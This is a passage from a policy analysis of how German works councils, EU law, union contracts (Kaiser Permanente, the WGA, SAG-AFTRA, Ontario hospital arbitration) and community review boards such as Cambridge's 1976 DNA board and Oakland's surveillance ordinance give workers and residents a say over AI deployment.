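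If the hospital with the ranking tool were in Germany and run by a private company, section 90 would require its managers to inform the council and hand over the relevant documents while they were still planning to use the tool. (Public bodies have staff councils under separate laws.) The managers would have to explain how the tool works and what effects it will have, according to Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a 2026 guide for employers from the digital-industry association Bitkom. They would then have to discuss the plan with the council early enough to take its suggestions into account.

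This is still consultation, because managers may reject every suggestion. The penalty for failing to inform the council is also small, a fine of up to €10,000. Managers must share the documents they have but, as Gehrmann and colleagues note, don't have to create new ones. If the vendor never supplied error rates for different groups of patients, the council can't use this right to make the hospital calculate them.

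Few nurses can judge a machine-learning model from its documents, so section 80(3) lets the council bring in an outside expert. For most subjects, the council must first show that it needs one. When it has to assess AI, the law treats the expert as necessary, so the hospital cannot object that the council already knows enough or that the IT department could explain the tool. The two sides still have to agree on the expert, the work and the fee the hospital will pay. If they can't, the council can ask a labour court for a ruling that replaces the hospital's consent.

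The council's strongest right comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which dates from 1972. It gives the council co-determination, a right to decide jointly with the employer, over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have read this much more broadly, to cover any device that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. The ranking tool probably qualifies, because it could record which nurse opened each alert and how long she took to reach the patient. Managers would need the council's consent even if they promised never to look at those records. Most workplace software records something about the person using it, so this monitoring rule has become the main way for German employees to influence AI.

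Under Section 95, an employer needs the council's consent for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. Subsection 2a, added in 2021, makes clear that this also applies when AI helps to draw up the guidelines. The hospital would still need the council's consent if it asked a model to write the criteria for moving nurses to another ward.

If the hospital and the council cannot agree on a matter that requires co-determination, either side can take it to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an impartial chair or have a court appoint one. The board first votes without the chair. If that vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, though a court can overturn it if the board exceeded its discretion.

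In the meantime the hospital is not allowed to launch the tool, and the council can ask a court to stop it if it tries. A delay of several months may give a manager with a launch date a stronger reason to compromise than any argument about surveillance. But the council does not have a true veto, because the chair may side with management and the board can then approve the tool on terms the council opposed.

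### Where the council's rights stop

The Hamburg Labour Court showed one limit of these rights in a ruling of 16 January 2024. A company's published guidelines allowed employees to use ChatGPT for work. The company did not install the software or provide accounts. Employees used ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts, and had to label any work they produced with its help. The corporate group's works council asked for an urgent order to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

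The court refused. The company could not use ChatGPT to monitor employees, because the information about who had used it, when and for what went to OpenAI and the company could not see it. Web browsers do record the sites people visit, but the company and the council already had an agreement about browsers. The council also relied on its separate right to help decide rules of conduct in the workplace, but the court held that the guidelines concerned how employees did their jobs, which is for management to decide.

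This ruling does not exempt chatbots in general. If the company had bought business accounts and its administrators could see how each employee used them, the council would have had a much stronger case. Gehrmann and colleagues give Microsoft Copilot, which companies usually provide through their own systems, as an example of a tool that triggers the council's rights. The council has the least power when staff use their own accounts, but the company then has little control over the confidential information they type into a chatbot. Many companies will want business accounts for that reason alone. Other courts need not follow the Hamburg decision, which a court of first instance made in urgent proceedings.

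On 5 December 2024 the Higher Labour Court of Hesse also narrowed the council's rights, holding that data-protection law falls outside enforceable co-determination under section 87(1) no. 6. Councils often want agreements to specify where the employer stores personal data and when it deletes that data. They can still ask for such rules, and an employer in a hurry may accept them, but they cannot rely on a conciliation board to impose them.

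The largest gap concerns the tool itself. The nurses may believe that the ranking is inaccurate, or that the hospital should hire two more nurses instead. Neither objection is about monitoring. The council can raise both during consultation, and it has some say over measures to protect employees' health, but it cannot make the hospital choose a more accurate product or hire more staff. If the hospital later cuts many jobs because of the tool, the council cannot forbid the cuts, but it can demand negotiations and can usually force the hospital to pay compensation under what German law calls a social plan.

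In practice the council may get more than this by bargaining. Managers need its consent for monitoring, so it can offer to agree quickly in return for better training or a promise about jobs. Employers may reasonably object that the council is using a privacy right to win something else. A council would answer that the law gives it no direct say on the matters its members care about most. Patients are not represented in these negotiations.

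### What a works agreement on AI contains

These negotiations usually end in a works agreement, a binding contract between the employer and the council. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest eleven parts for an agreement on AI. The right-hand column shows what each part could settle for the ranking tool.

| Part of the agreement | What it could settle at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Aims and principles | Whether the tool only advises, so that nurses decide whom to see first |
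| Subject and scope | Whether the agreement covers this tool alone or all software with AI in it |
| Introducing and changing systems | What managers must disclose before a purchase, how long a pilot lasts and which updates require new talks |
| Rights of the people affected | How a nurse can see and correct the tool's records about her |
| Employees' duties and liability | Whether a nurse must explain why she ignored the ranking, and who is responsible for an error |
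| Training | How many paid hours of training nurses get before launch |
| Effects on working conditions | What managers must do if alerts add to the workload |
| Monitoring of behaviour and performance | Which records managers may open, and whether they may compare nurses' response times |
| The council's rights to check | Which logs and fault reports the council can inspect |
| Resolving conflicts | Who tries to settle a dispute before it goes to a conciliation board |
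| Relation to other agreements | Which rule applies if an older IT agreement conflicts with this one |

A company can make a separate AI agreement, add rules on AI to a general IT agreement, or negotiate each new system when it arrives. Gehrmann and colleagues say that employers mainly want a simple procedure that lets them introduce systems faster, while councils want to enforce their rights. A framework agreement can serve both, because the employer knows in advance which steps it must take and the council does not have to fight about access to information every time. But neither side can force the other to sign one. The council can insist on joint decisions only about the particular systems and matters that the law covers.

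The agreement's wording on scope can determine how much its other terms protect employees. If it covers "the ranking tool" and the vendor later adds a feature that predicts which nurses are likely to resign, managers might argue that this is an ordinary update. A clause that defines a change by its effects, such as any new use of employees' data, would leave less room for that argument.

German law also complicates bargaining for an end date. Unless a works agreement provides otherwise, either side can end it with three months' notice. But on matters that require co-determination, the agreement's rules normally stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. This protects nurses from an employer who wants to cancel the limits on monitoring, but it also means the council can't switch off the tool by letting the agreement expire. The council would have to negotiate a clause that ends permission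 to use the tool on a fixed date.

### How councils fare in practice

Legal rights matter less if employers ignore them or works councils don't use them. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) tested whether this happens in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a study for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. They surveyed managers at 385 German companies with works councils in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and interviewed council members at 224 of these companies in the first year and 233 in the second. The sample left out companies with fewer than 50 employees and concentrated on industries where AI seemed most useful.

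The survey found what Krzywdzinski and Wotschack call two worlds of co-determination. In about half of the companies, managers regularly worked with the council on new technology. In the rest, councils reported little or no involvement and had to fight even for their legal rights. Disputes at these companies were typically about how long a pilot should last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how managers could use data about employees' performance. Both kinds of company existed in every industry, though cooperation was somewhat more common in large companies.

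Councils had the least influence during planning, when the most could still be changed. In 2025, only 35 per cent took part in planning new technology, while 53 per cent took part in introducing it and 44 per cent in monitoring its use. German employers have a legal duty to consult the council during planning, so the low figure suggests that many consult it late, as a formality or not at all. None of the three figures had changed significantly since 2024.

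Councils became better informed. The share that said management had told them enough to understand the company's AI rose from 25 to 37 per cent, and the share with sufficient opportunities for training rose from 42 to 57 per cent. The share that had taken no steps to build their own expertise in AI fell from 70 per cent in 2024 to 51 per cent a year later.

Only 16 per cent of councils used their right to an outside expert in 2024, and 17 per cent in 2025. Some may not have needed one, but money is another likely reason. The employer pays for the expert, and the special rule applies only to AI, so a company can save money by arguing that a product is ordinary software. In 2025, 28 per cent of council members reported disputes with management over what counts as AI, up from 22 per cent.

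Agreements about AI are spreading quickly from a very low base. Four companies had a specialised AI agreement in 2024 and 31 had one in 2025. The group of companies taking part changed between the two years, which could have distorted the comparison, so Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also looked at the 160 companies that took part in both. Among these, the number with an AI agreement rose from 2 to 12, which suggests that the growth is real. The number with an agreement on using IT systems also rose, from 17 to 23, while the number with an agreement on how to introduce new technology stayed at 29, so companies are adding more rules about using systems than about deciding to adopt them.

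Sceptics could point out that Germany has had strong rights for decades and half of its councils still struggle to get a hearing, while supporters could reply that employees in the other half would have even less influence without a law to invoke. The survey doesn't show how much the rights add, because every company in it had a council. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar companies that have none.

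Krzywdzinski and Wotschack see greater acceptance of AI among employees as one benefit of cooperation, and their first survey found that employees accepted AI more readily where the council took part. Cooperation may have caused the acceptance, but managers may also find it easier to cooperate when they are introducing a tool that employees already like.

### What EU law requires

Most EU countries give employees weaker rights over technology than Germany does, but all must meet some common standards. Under a 2002 directive, each country chooses whether to cover companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Employers above the threshold must inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. They should try to reach an agreement, but they do not have to reach one.

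Even a right to consultation can temporarily stop an AI tool if a court enforces it. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, which could give an opinion on the tools but not veto them. The company had described their use as a pilot, but the court treated it as the start of deployment because employees were already using the tools.

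EU law gives the strongest rights to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Under the directive, platforms must explain their automated systems to workers, who can ask a human to review important decisions. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The representatives may use an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. A courier may therefore have clearer rights over an algorithm than a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software to set the pace of work.

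The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers. It classes many systems for recruiting, assessing and managing workers as high-risk. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, but this duty gives them no right to object. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the workplace systems on the Act's list is 2 December 2027. Countries may keep or pass laws that protect workers better, so the German rules continue to apply in the meantime.

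Data-protection law fills some of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from important decisions that a computer makes alone. A manager who approves every recommendation without checking it does not satisfy this rule. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that a human must check whether the result is correct and plausible before making the decision. But Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The GDPR also gives rights mainly to individuals, who rarely see how a tool treats a whole group.

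Aloisi and De Stefano want a new EU law, the Quality Jobs Act, to set minimum rights for workers in every industry. Employers would have to disclose the systems they use, assess the risks before and during deployment, and suspend any system that causes harm. They would stay responsible for software bought from a vendor. Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to bargain over the introduction and design of these systems, and they cite an OECD experiment in three German firms as evidence that consultation can improve jobs without losing the productivity gains. The duty to suspend harmful systems would be particularly useful to workers, because most existing rights apply mainly before launch. Employers could fairly object to another set of rules on top of the GDPR and an AI Act whose main duties have not yet begun.

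The new law may not contain any of this. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, made algorithmic management one of five areas in its consultation on the act. Pape (2026) wrote in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that it remained to be seen whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five. According to a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation demanded binding legislation and complained that the Commission was still considering non-binding options.

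The Commission had not published its proposal by 7 December 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, its executive vice-president for social rights, had hoped for adoption early that month, but publication was by then scheduled for 15 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Unions were already asking the Commission to rework the text. After publication, the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final version. If that is a directive, each country will then need time to write it into national law.

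## Union contracts on AI and the Kaiser Permanente case

No American law gives employees a works council, so those who want a binding say over AI usually need a union. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. A union negotiates a collective agreement, a contract that usually lasts several years and sets pay and working conditions for everyone in the jobs the union represents. If the employer breaks the contract, the union can file a formal complaint called a grievance, and an independent arbitrator can rule on it.

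American labour law requires employers to negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business decisions such as which software to buy. A union may not strike to force negotiations over those decisions. If the hospital with the ranking tool were a private American one, its nurses could insist on negotiating over how the tool would affect their workload, but they could discuss whether the hospital should buy it only if managers agreed.

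Managers at Kaiser Permanente were willing to involve workers in decisions about AI, up to a point. Kaiser is a non-profit that insures 12.9 million people and runs hospitals and clinics. In 2025 it reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees. The fullest account is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, a report from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). It describes the agreement as the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to involve workers in every phase of decisions about AI.

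Thomas Kochan, the lead author, has studied Kaiser's relations with its unions since 1997 and had advised both sides. In autumn 2024 he suggested that the Alliance's leaders set up a special group to negotiate on AI. He also proposed involving workers in four stages: defining the problem, designing the technology and the work around it, training staff, and helping people whose jobs change. He then presented these ideas to a joint committee of managers and union leaders, and the two sides adopted much of his advice.

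Before bargaining began, Kochan and his colleagues agreed to observe it without advising, although he later repeated his presentation at both sides' request. Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft of the report before publication. The researchers sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's. Their report includes plenty of criticism, but its praise for the process is partly praise for Kochan's own suggestions, and it has better evidence of the unions' thinking than of management's.

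### Why Kaiser was an unusual place to try

After a period of strikes in the 1990s, Kaiser and its unions formed a partnership that has lasted 29 years. An early agreement under the partnership protects workers from layoffs when Kaiser restructures or brings in new technology. That agreement is still in force, so the negotiators in 2025 spent little time on job losses, which could easily have dominated the talks at another employer.

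Since 2005 Kaiser has also had "unit-based teams", in which staff and managers from one department, often with its doctors or dentists, meet regularly to improve how they work. More than 3,500 of these teams are active, and they gave the negotiators a way to collect ideas from the wards. If an employer copied the AI agreement without the protection from layoffs, its workers might be much less willing to point out tasks a machine could do.

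### Bargaining over interests

In February 2025, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders met to discuss the coming negotiations. Unions and employers normally prepare separately, so a joint conference of this size was rare. In workshops on AI, some participants feared for their jobs, while others already used AI at work and wanted to know how they could influence what came next. The leaders' speeches suggested that pay would be harder to settle than AI. Alliance leaders wanted to make up for their members' wage losses to inflation, and Kaiser's leaders warned of difficult years ahead.

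The two sides assigned AI issues to a separate subgroup, which used interest-based bargaining. In this method, each side first explains why it wants something, and the two then look for a solution that meets both sides' needs, instead of stating demands and haggling towards a compromise. Kaiser's facilitators illustrated the difference with an orange that two people want. If one wants the juice and the other wants the peel for a cake, both can have everything they need, whereas cutting the orange in half would give each person only half the part they want.

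The subgroup had 17 union representatives and 17 from management. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time, and talked for more than 150 hours. Its members heard from Kaiser's head of AI, a psychologist who studies how AI affects people's sense of their work, and a surgeon who had helped introduce a surgical robot. Some members used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort their own ideas into categories.

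The method helped most with the apparent conflict between speed and consultation. Managers' most frequent concern was that Kaiser had to choose and introduce technology faster. Union representatives answered that leaving workers out had slowed Kaiser down, and described tools it had bought before asking the people who would use them. Both sides came to accept that moving too fast could lead to expensive repairs later. Managers who had at first defended the existing procedures eventually agreed to a new joint body.

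Negotiators can only reconcile interests that people disclose. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees and did not want another, but they never said so openly, so the unions could not respond. Few of the managers at the negotiations chose technology for Kaiser, and some union representatives wondered who did. Kochan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traditional bargaining could not have produced the agreement. They may be right, since Kaiser had no obvious duty to discuss much of what the agreement covers, but a single case without a comparison cannot show that they are.

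### Inception, override and inventory

The unions wanted workers to take part from the "inception" of a new technology, meaning when someone defines a problem and starts to consider solutions. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when implementation planning began, by which time Kaiser would normally have chosen a product. They argued that many decisions involve confidential information, that judging software takes specialist knowledge, and that different parts of Kaiser buy their own software. One manager also worried that nobody could be sure when inception was, because ideas and pilots begin in many places, and that a promise to involve workers by then would invite constant grievances.

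The objection to the word is reasonable, but acting on it could also keep workers out of the early stages, as Kochan and colleagues observe. A contract could avoid the problem by naming events that are easy to date, such as the day Kaiser first asks vendors for bids, but the negotiators did not do this.

Everyone in the subgroup liked the idea of keeping a "human in the loop", but they disagreed about which human it should be. Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them, so a nurse can override an algorithm whatever the contract says. The unions replied that many of their members have no licence. For example, a receptionist who can hear that a caller is struggling to breathe has good reason to ignore software that offers an appointment next week. Without protection in the contract, she might have to defend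 that choice to a supervisor.

Union representatives also repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools Kaiser already used, including AI features inside other software, but managers kept replying that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute this largely to Kaiser's decentralised purchasing, and perhaps to the shortage of IT specialists in the talks. If they are right, the problem goes beyond secrecy, because an employer that can't list its AI tools can't reliably warn the union about them and will struggle to check them for faults.

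The subgroup settled most of these points with general wording.

| Subject | What the unions wanted | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A part in defining problems and choosing solutions | Employees' input throughout a process that "may include" identifying problems |
| Override | Respect for the judgement of all staff, licensed or not | Human evaluation and the ability to intervene, "as appropriate" |
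| Inventory | A full list of AI tools in use | Discussion of "current technology utilization" |
| Hiring, appraisal and discipline | Openness about how managers use AI | Permission to raise these subjects in a joint task force |
| Monitoring of productivity or performance | No monitoring without workers' knowledge | Notice to the union of new AI tools, "per local practice" |

### What the task force can do

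The agreement, which one of the Alliance's unions published as UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025), sets up a task force with five members from the unions and five from management. The task force mainly considers technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's markets, the regions where it operates, but it can look at other large projects if its members agree. A ranking tool for a single hospital would normally be too small for the task force to consider.

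The union and Kaiser have an equal number of seats on the task force, but it doesn't decide which tools to deploy. Its job is to share information, discuss plans, identify training needs and make recommendations. The agreement has no rule for voting or breaking a deadlock, because an advisory body doesn't need one. If all five union members opposed a tool, Kaiser could still buy it. The agreement describes the task force as "not think tank or discussion forum", but most of the tasks it lists are forms of discussion.

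Through the task force, union leaders will hear about national projects from people who can change them, and early enough to object, if the right executives attend. Kochan and colleagues therefore urge Kaiser to appoint the executives who decide which technology to buy, as well as labour-relations staff. Under the agreement, the unions also keep their existing, stronger rights to receive notice of changes in each region and bargain over their effects.

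The unit-based teams are to receive training in innovation and suggest problems that AI might solve. Kaiser will improve the database that records their projects, so that a team in Oregon can see what another has tried in Georgia. Asking teams for ideas makes more sense for AI than it would have for electronic records, because many employees can already open a chatbot on a laptop or phone, while electronic records required a huge investment before anyone on a ward could use them. But a team can only propose, and the negotiators never settled which body would pass its ideas upwards. They considered Kaiser's regional partnership councils but worried that these were overloaded and worked differently from place to place.

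The firmest promise in the text is that Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. But it must do so "per local practice", so the timing and form of the notice depend on each region's habits. Disputes about this promise can go only through the procedures in local contracts, not those in the national agreement. If Kaiser introduced one monitoring tool nationwide without notice, the unions might have to fight the same case region by region and could get different rulings.

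An agreement like this would give the team of nurses with the ranking tool a place to suggest something better, and would require the hospital to notify their union if it used the tool to time them. It would not let them stop the launch, whereas a German works council could do so while it negotiated over monitoring. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's opening statement of shared values creates no clear, enforceable guidelines.

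### Two strikes and a long wait

Kaiser and the unions cooperated on AI but not on pay. The old contract expired on 30 September 2025 with no replacement, and the Alliance's unions went on strike for five days in October. UNAC/UHCP, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, then held a four-week strike that ended in February 2026. That month Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining and said it would negotiate only with individual local unions. The unions later accepted a pay rise of 21.5 per cent over four years, which Kaiser had offered the previous October.

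The AI agreement survived because the two sides attached it to every local contract in March 2026. They also promised to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership. Kochan and colleagues hope that working together on AI will help to rebuild trust. It could equally damage trust, because a task force that can only make recommendations depends on goodwill, and the negotiations had used up much of it.

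Kaiser and the Alliance had 120 days from ratification to set up the task force, which put the deadline in the summer. In July, Kochan and colleagues described its launch as still to come. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database. By early December, neither side appeared to have published an account of what the task force had discussed or recommended. The task force may be working without reporting publicly, but so far there is no public evidence that the agreement has changed a deployment decision.

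The same article lists as one of the researchers' findings that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. In the original report, union representatives argued this during the talks and managers seemed to accept it, but nobody measured it.

Complaints about AI at Kaiser have continued. In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026), which deals partly with Kaiser, workers blame automated triage and cuts in triage staff for dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. The agreement may not help them, because it covers only the Alliance's members, about a quarter of Kaiser's workforce. A second group of unions, the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, bargains separately. Many AI tools will affect members of both groups, but the negotiators left open whether the Coalition would have a place on the task force.

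### Contracts that restrict AI directly

Hollywood's unions sought rules on AI more than committees. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, text produced by AI does not count as a writer's work or as source material. A studio therefore can't have a chatbot write a first draft and then pay a person the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was produced by AI.

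Just over 90 per cent of voting members approved the successor contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030 (WGA, 2026). According to the WGA's summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and adds a rule on training. A studio that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask for a discussion, including about payment. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the union also gained wider access to information about how studios use AI. The writers therefore have firm rules for using AI on their own scripts, but for training models they won notice and a discussion, which is much closer to what Kaiser's unions got.

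Actors have a different problem, because a studio can copy their faces and voices. When SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, settled its own strike in 2023, it won what it described to members as its first "consent and compensation guardrails" on AI. An actor whose likeness a studio wants to recreate can refuse or ask to be paid. That doesn't help if the studio invents a performer instead. The union's 2026 contract covers these "synthetic performers", which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as created entirely by generative AI and not modelled on a specific person.

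How much protection the new rule gives is open to argument. RedShark News reports that producers must demonstrate "significant additional value" before they replace a live actor with an AI performer, and that union leaders expect this rule, backed by arbitration, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. But in the union's own wording, published in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), producers "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role without such value. A producer could argue that an intention is not a promise, and that saving a lot of money is a significant value. The union would answer that the arbitration clause shows the rule is meant to be binding. Both readings are plausible until an arbitrator decides a case. Members approved the contract with 91.4 per cent of the vote, according to Screen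 Daily.

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel, casino and catering workers, combines rules on technology with local bargaining. Its Las Vegas affiliate won contracts in 2023 that require casino companies to give advance notice of technology that will affect jobs, train workers for the new jobs it creates and compensate workers it replaces. Employers may still automate jobs under these terms. The union also has a company-wide agreement with the catering firm Aramark, which Kochan and colleagues describe as a framework for local negotiations over technology at convention centres, ballparks and other venues.

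These contracts are easier to enforce than Kaiser's, because an arbitrator can decide whether a studio disclosed an AI draft or a casino gave notice. Hollywood's unions also have advantages that nurses lack, because they bargain with all the major studios at once and their members produce scripts and performances that are easy to identify. Hospital AI is often hidden inside the software that holds patients' records, and a rule against using it for a particular purpose has little effect if the union can't find out where the AI is.

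Contract rules on AI can also become outdated faster than a committee. Both Hollywood contracts last four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time for wording about AI to stay fixed. Kaiser's task force can discuss tools that nobody had imagined when the parties signed. A union can have both rules and a committee, and Kochan and colleagues advise Kaiser and the Alliance to learn from contracts with stronger protections. They suggest that the Kaiser agreement may have fewer such protections because local contracts cover these matters.

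### When employers will not agree

Many unions can't get an employer to discuss AI at all. Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, says employers in several industries have flatly refused to negotiate on it. Phan Nay (2026) reports in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* that these employers tell unions that nobody knows what AI is yet and that it is changing too fast.

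The employers' concern about defining AI is reasonable, because software vendors add AI features in routine updates, and a manager who promised notice of every one could break the contract without knowing it. Braunwarth replies that her union local, which represents about 10,000 film and theatre workers, already has a contract that defines AI and protects employees from some of its effects. Uncertainty about AI is also a reason to agree on a procedure early, since an employer that waits to negotiate until everyone understands the technology may have finished deploying it before talks begin.

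In Ontario, a dispute over AI in hospitals went to arbitrators. Provincial law bars hospital staff from striking, and nurses are challenging the ban in court, according to the Ontario Nurses' Association's *ONA serves province, advancing Charter fight for nurses’ bargaining rights* (2026). When hospitals and a union can't agree on a new contract, a board of arbitrators writes the disputed terms, a process called interest arbitration. It differs from interest-based bargaining because outsiders impose the result.

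The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) wanted a contract clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The hospitals did not agree, and on 17 August 2026 a three-member board refused to add the clause, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board held that the contract's article on technological change was already broad enough to include AI. The decision covered 14,000 technical and therapeutic staff at 57 hospitals.

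If a hospital later introduces AI and claims that the old article doesn't apply, OPSEU can quote the board's reasoning. But clauses on technological change often require notice only after an employer has decided on a change that will significantly affect jobs. OPSEU had asked for notice earlier, when hospitals expected to use AI but hadn't yet decided to, which is when staff have the best chance of influencing the choice.

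Arbitrators' approach makes it difficult for unions to win new kinds of protection. CUPE's *OHA and OCHU Award* (2024), which covers other Ontario hospital workers, tried to reproduce what the two sides would have agreed in free bargaining, expected a union to demonstrate the need for a change, and preferred gradual changes. This is a sensible way to stop either side from winning in arbitration what it could not have won by negotiating. But it means that unions without the right to strike may have to wait for AI protections until other unions have won them.

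OPSEU's contract expires on 31 March 2027, so the union can soon ask again. It now raises AI in almost every negotiation in the province. Canadian HR Reporter notes that CUPE, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, is also asking for bans on emotion recognition and on decisions that AI makes alone. CUPE bargains for almost 310,000 Ontario workers. It advises its local branches that no single clause on AI can protect workers, and that they should build up protections over several rounds of bargaining. To persuade the next hospital board, OPSEU would probably need examples of AI tools that hospitals introduced under the old wording without telling the staff who had to use them.

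## Letting affected communities approve or refuse AI systems

Unions bargain only for the people they represent, and many AI systems mainly affect people who have no contract with the deployer. For example, a driver can't pressure the police to remove a number-plate camera by striking or cancelling a subscription, and she can opt out only by not driving. Supporters of community approval argue that people who bear a system's risks without having chosen it should be able to refuse it, much as a patient can refuse an operation. One driver can't refuse a camera for the whole street, so residents would have to decide together, by voting or through an elected council.

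Supporters also argue that consultation comes too late if it begins after the decision to build a system, because the organisation has already spent money on it and residents can discuss only its details. According to the OECD essay on stakeholder involvement, official frameworks often confuse asking for people's views with giving them binding power over a system. Public bodies in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Amsterdam, for example, consulted residents about tools for child welfare and welfare benefits but kept the power to decide. Mushkani proposes a civic "Right to AI" for systems that affect public space. It would give residents information, real power over the decision and a way to challenge it, and would require cities to reconsider each system periodically.

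### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

One precedent comes from genetics. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether the work could create something dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and Harvard wanted a P3. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper story in June.

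Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of the research, reports in its *Current Opinion* that the city council held two public hearings and then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and later extended the moratorium, so the universities could not begin these experiments while the board was studying them.

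The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his choice in a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976). He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because he thought they were the ones who disagreed and few of them had an open mind. His appointees included a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. They could ask Harvard and MIT for reports and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

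The board recommended that research in P3 laboratories go ahead under the NIH's guidelines and some extra conditions. The most important condition required these experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Each institution also had to write a safety manual, train its staff, check whether the bacteria were surviving inside its workers, and put a community representative on its safety committee. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make the conditions law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned the most dangerous experiments. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

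Dalton reported at the time, in *DNA, Eventually*, that the board of residents was praised by both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it. The biochemist Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the safety question in 1973, said the board's work should end doubts about whether the public could handle complex technical issues. Her speech appears in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

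Meselson thought one condition was stricter than necessary. The board had taken the idea of requiring weakened bacteria from a University of Michigan study, so its members had to understand and choose between several experts' proposals rather than invent a safeguard themselves. That is easier, and probably closer to what a community would do with an AI system.

The case is good evidence that people without specialist training can judge a technical dispute if they have months to study it and can question both sides. It is weaker evidence for a panel of only laypeople, because the members included an infectious-disease doctor, the city's health commissioner and a public-health nurse. The scientists also praised the board after it had let the research continue, and some might have doubted its competence if it had said no. Many scientists were willing to explain the risks in public, an advantage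 that residents judging AI often lack. A vendor may refuse to explain how its model works, and its own employees may be the only people who know.

The board could only give advice, while the council had the power to stop the experiments through the city's authority over public health.

### How surveillance ordinances work

Similarly, more than a dozen American cities and counties now have ordinances that require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police or another agency can use it. Oakland, California's 2018 ordinance covers licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, software that monitors social media and many other tools. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) also banned predictive policing and most uses of facial recognition, so the police can't keep asking the council to approve new products of either kind.

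For technology that the ordinance allows, Oakland follows five steps.

1. **Notice.** Before city staff apply for a grant or ask vendors for proposals, they must tell the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel that advises the council.
2. **Reports.** The agency writes an impact report and a policy on how it will use the technology.
3. **Advice.** The commission reviews both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it takes longer than 90 days, the agency can go to the council without its advice.
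4. **Decision.** The council holds a public hearing and votes.
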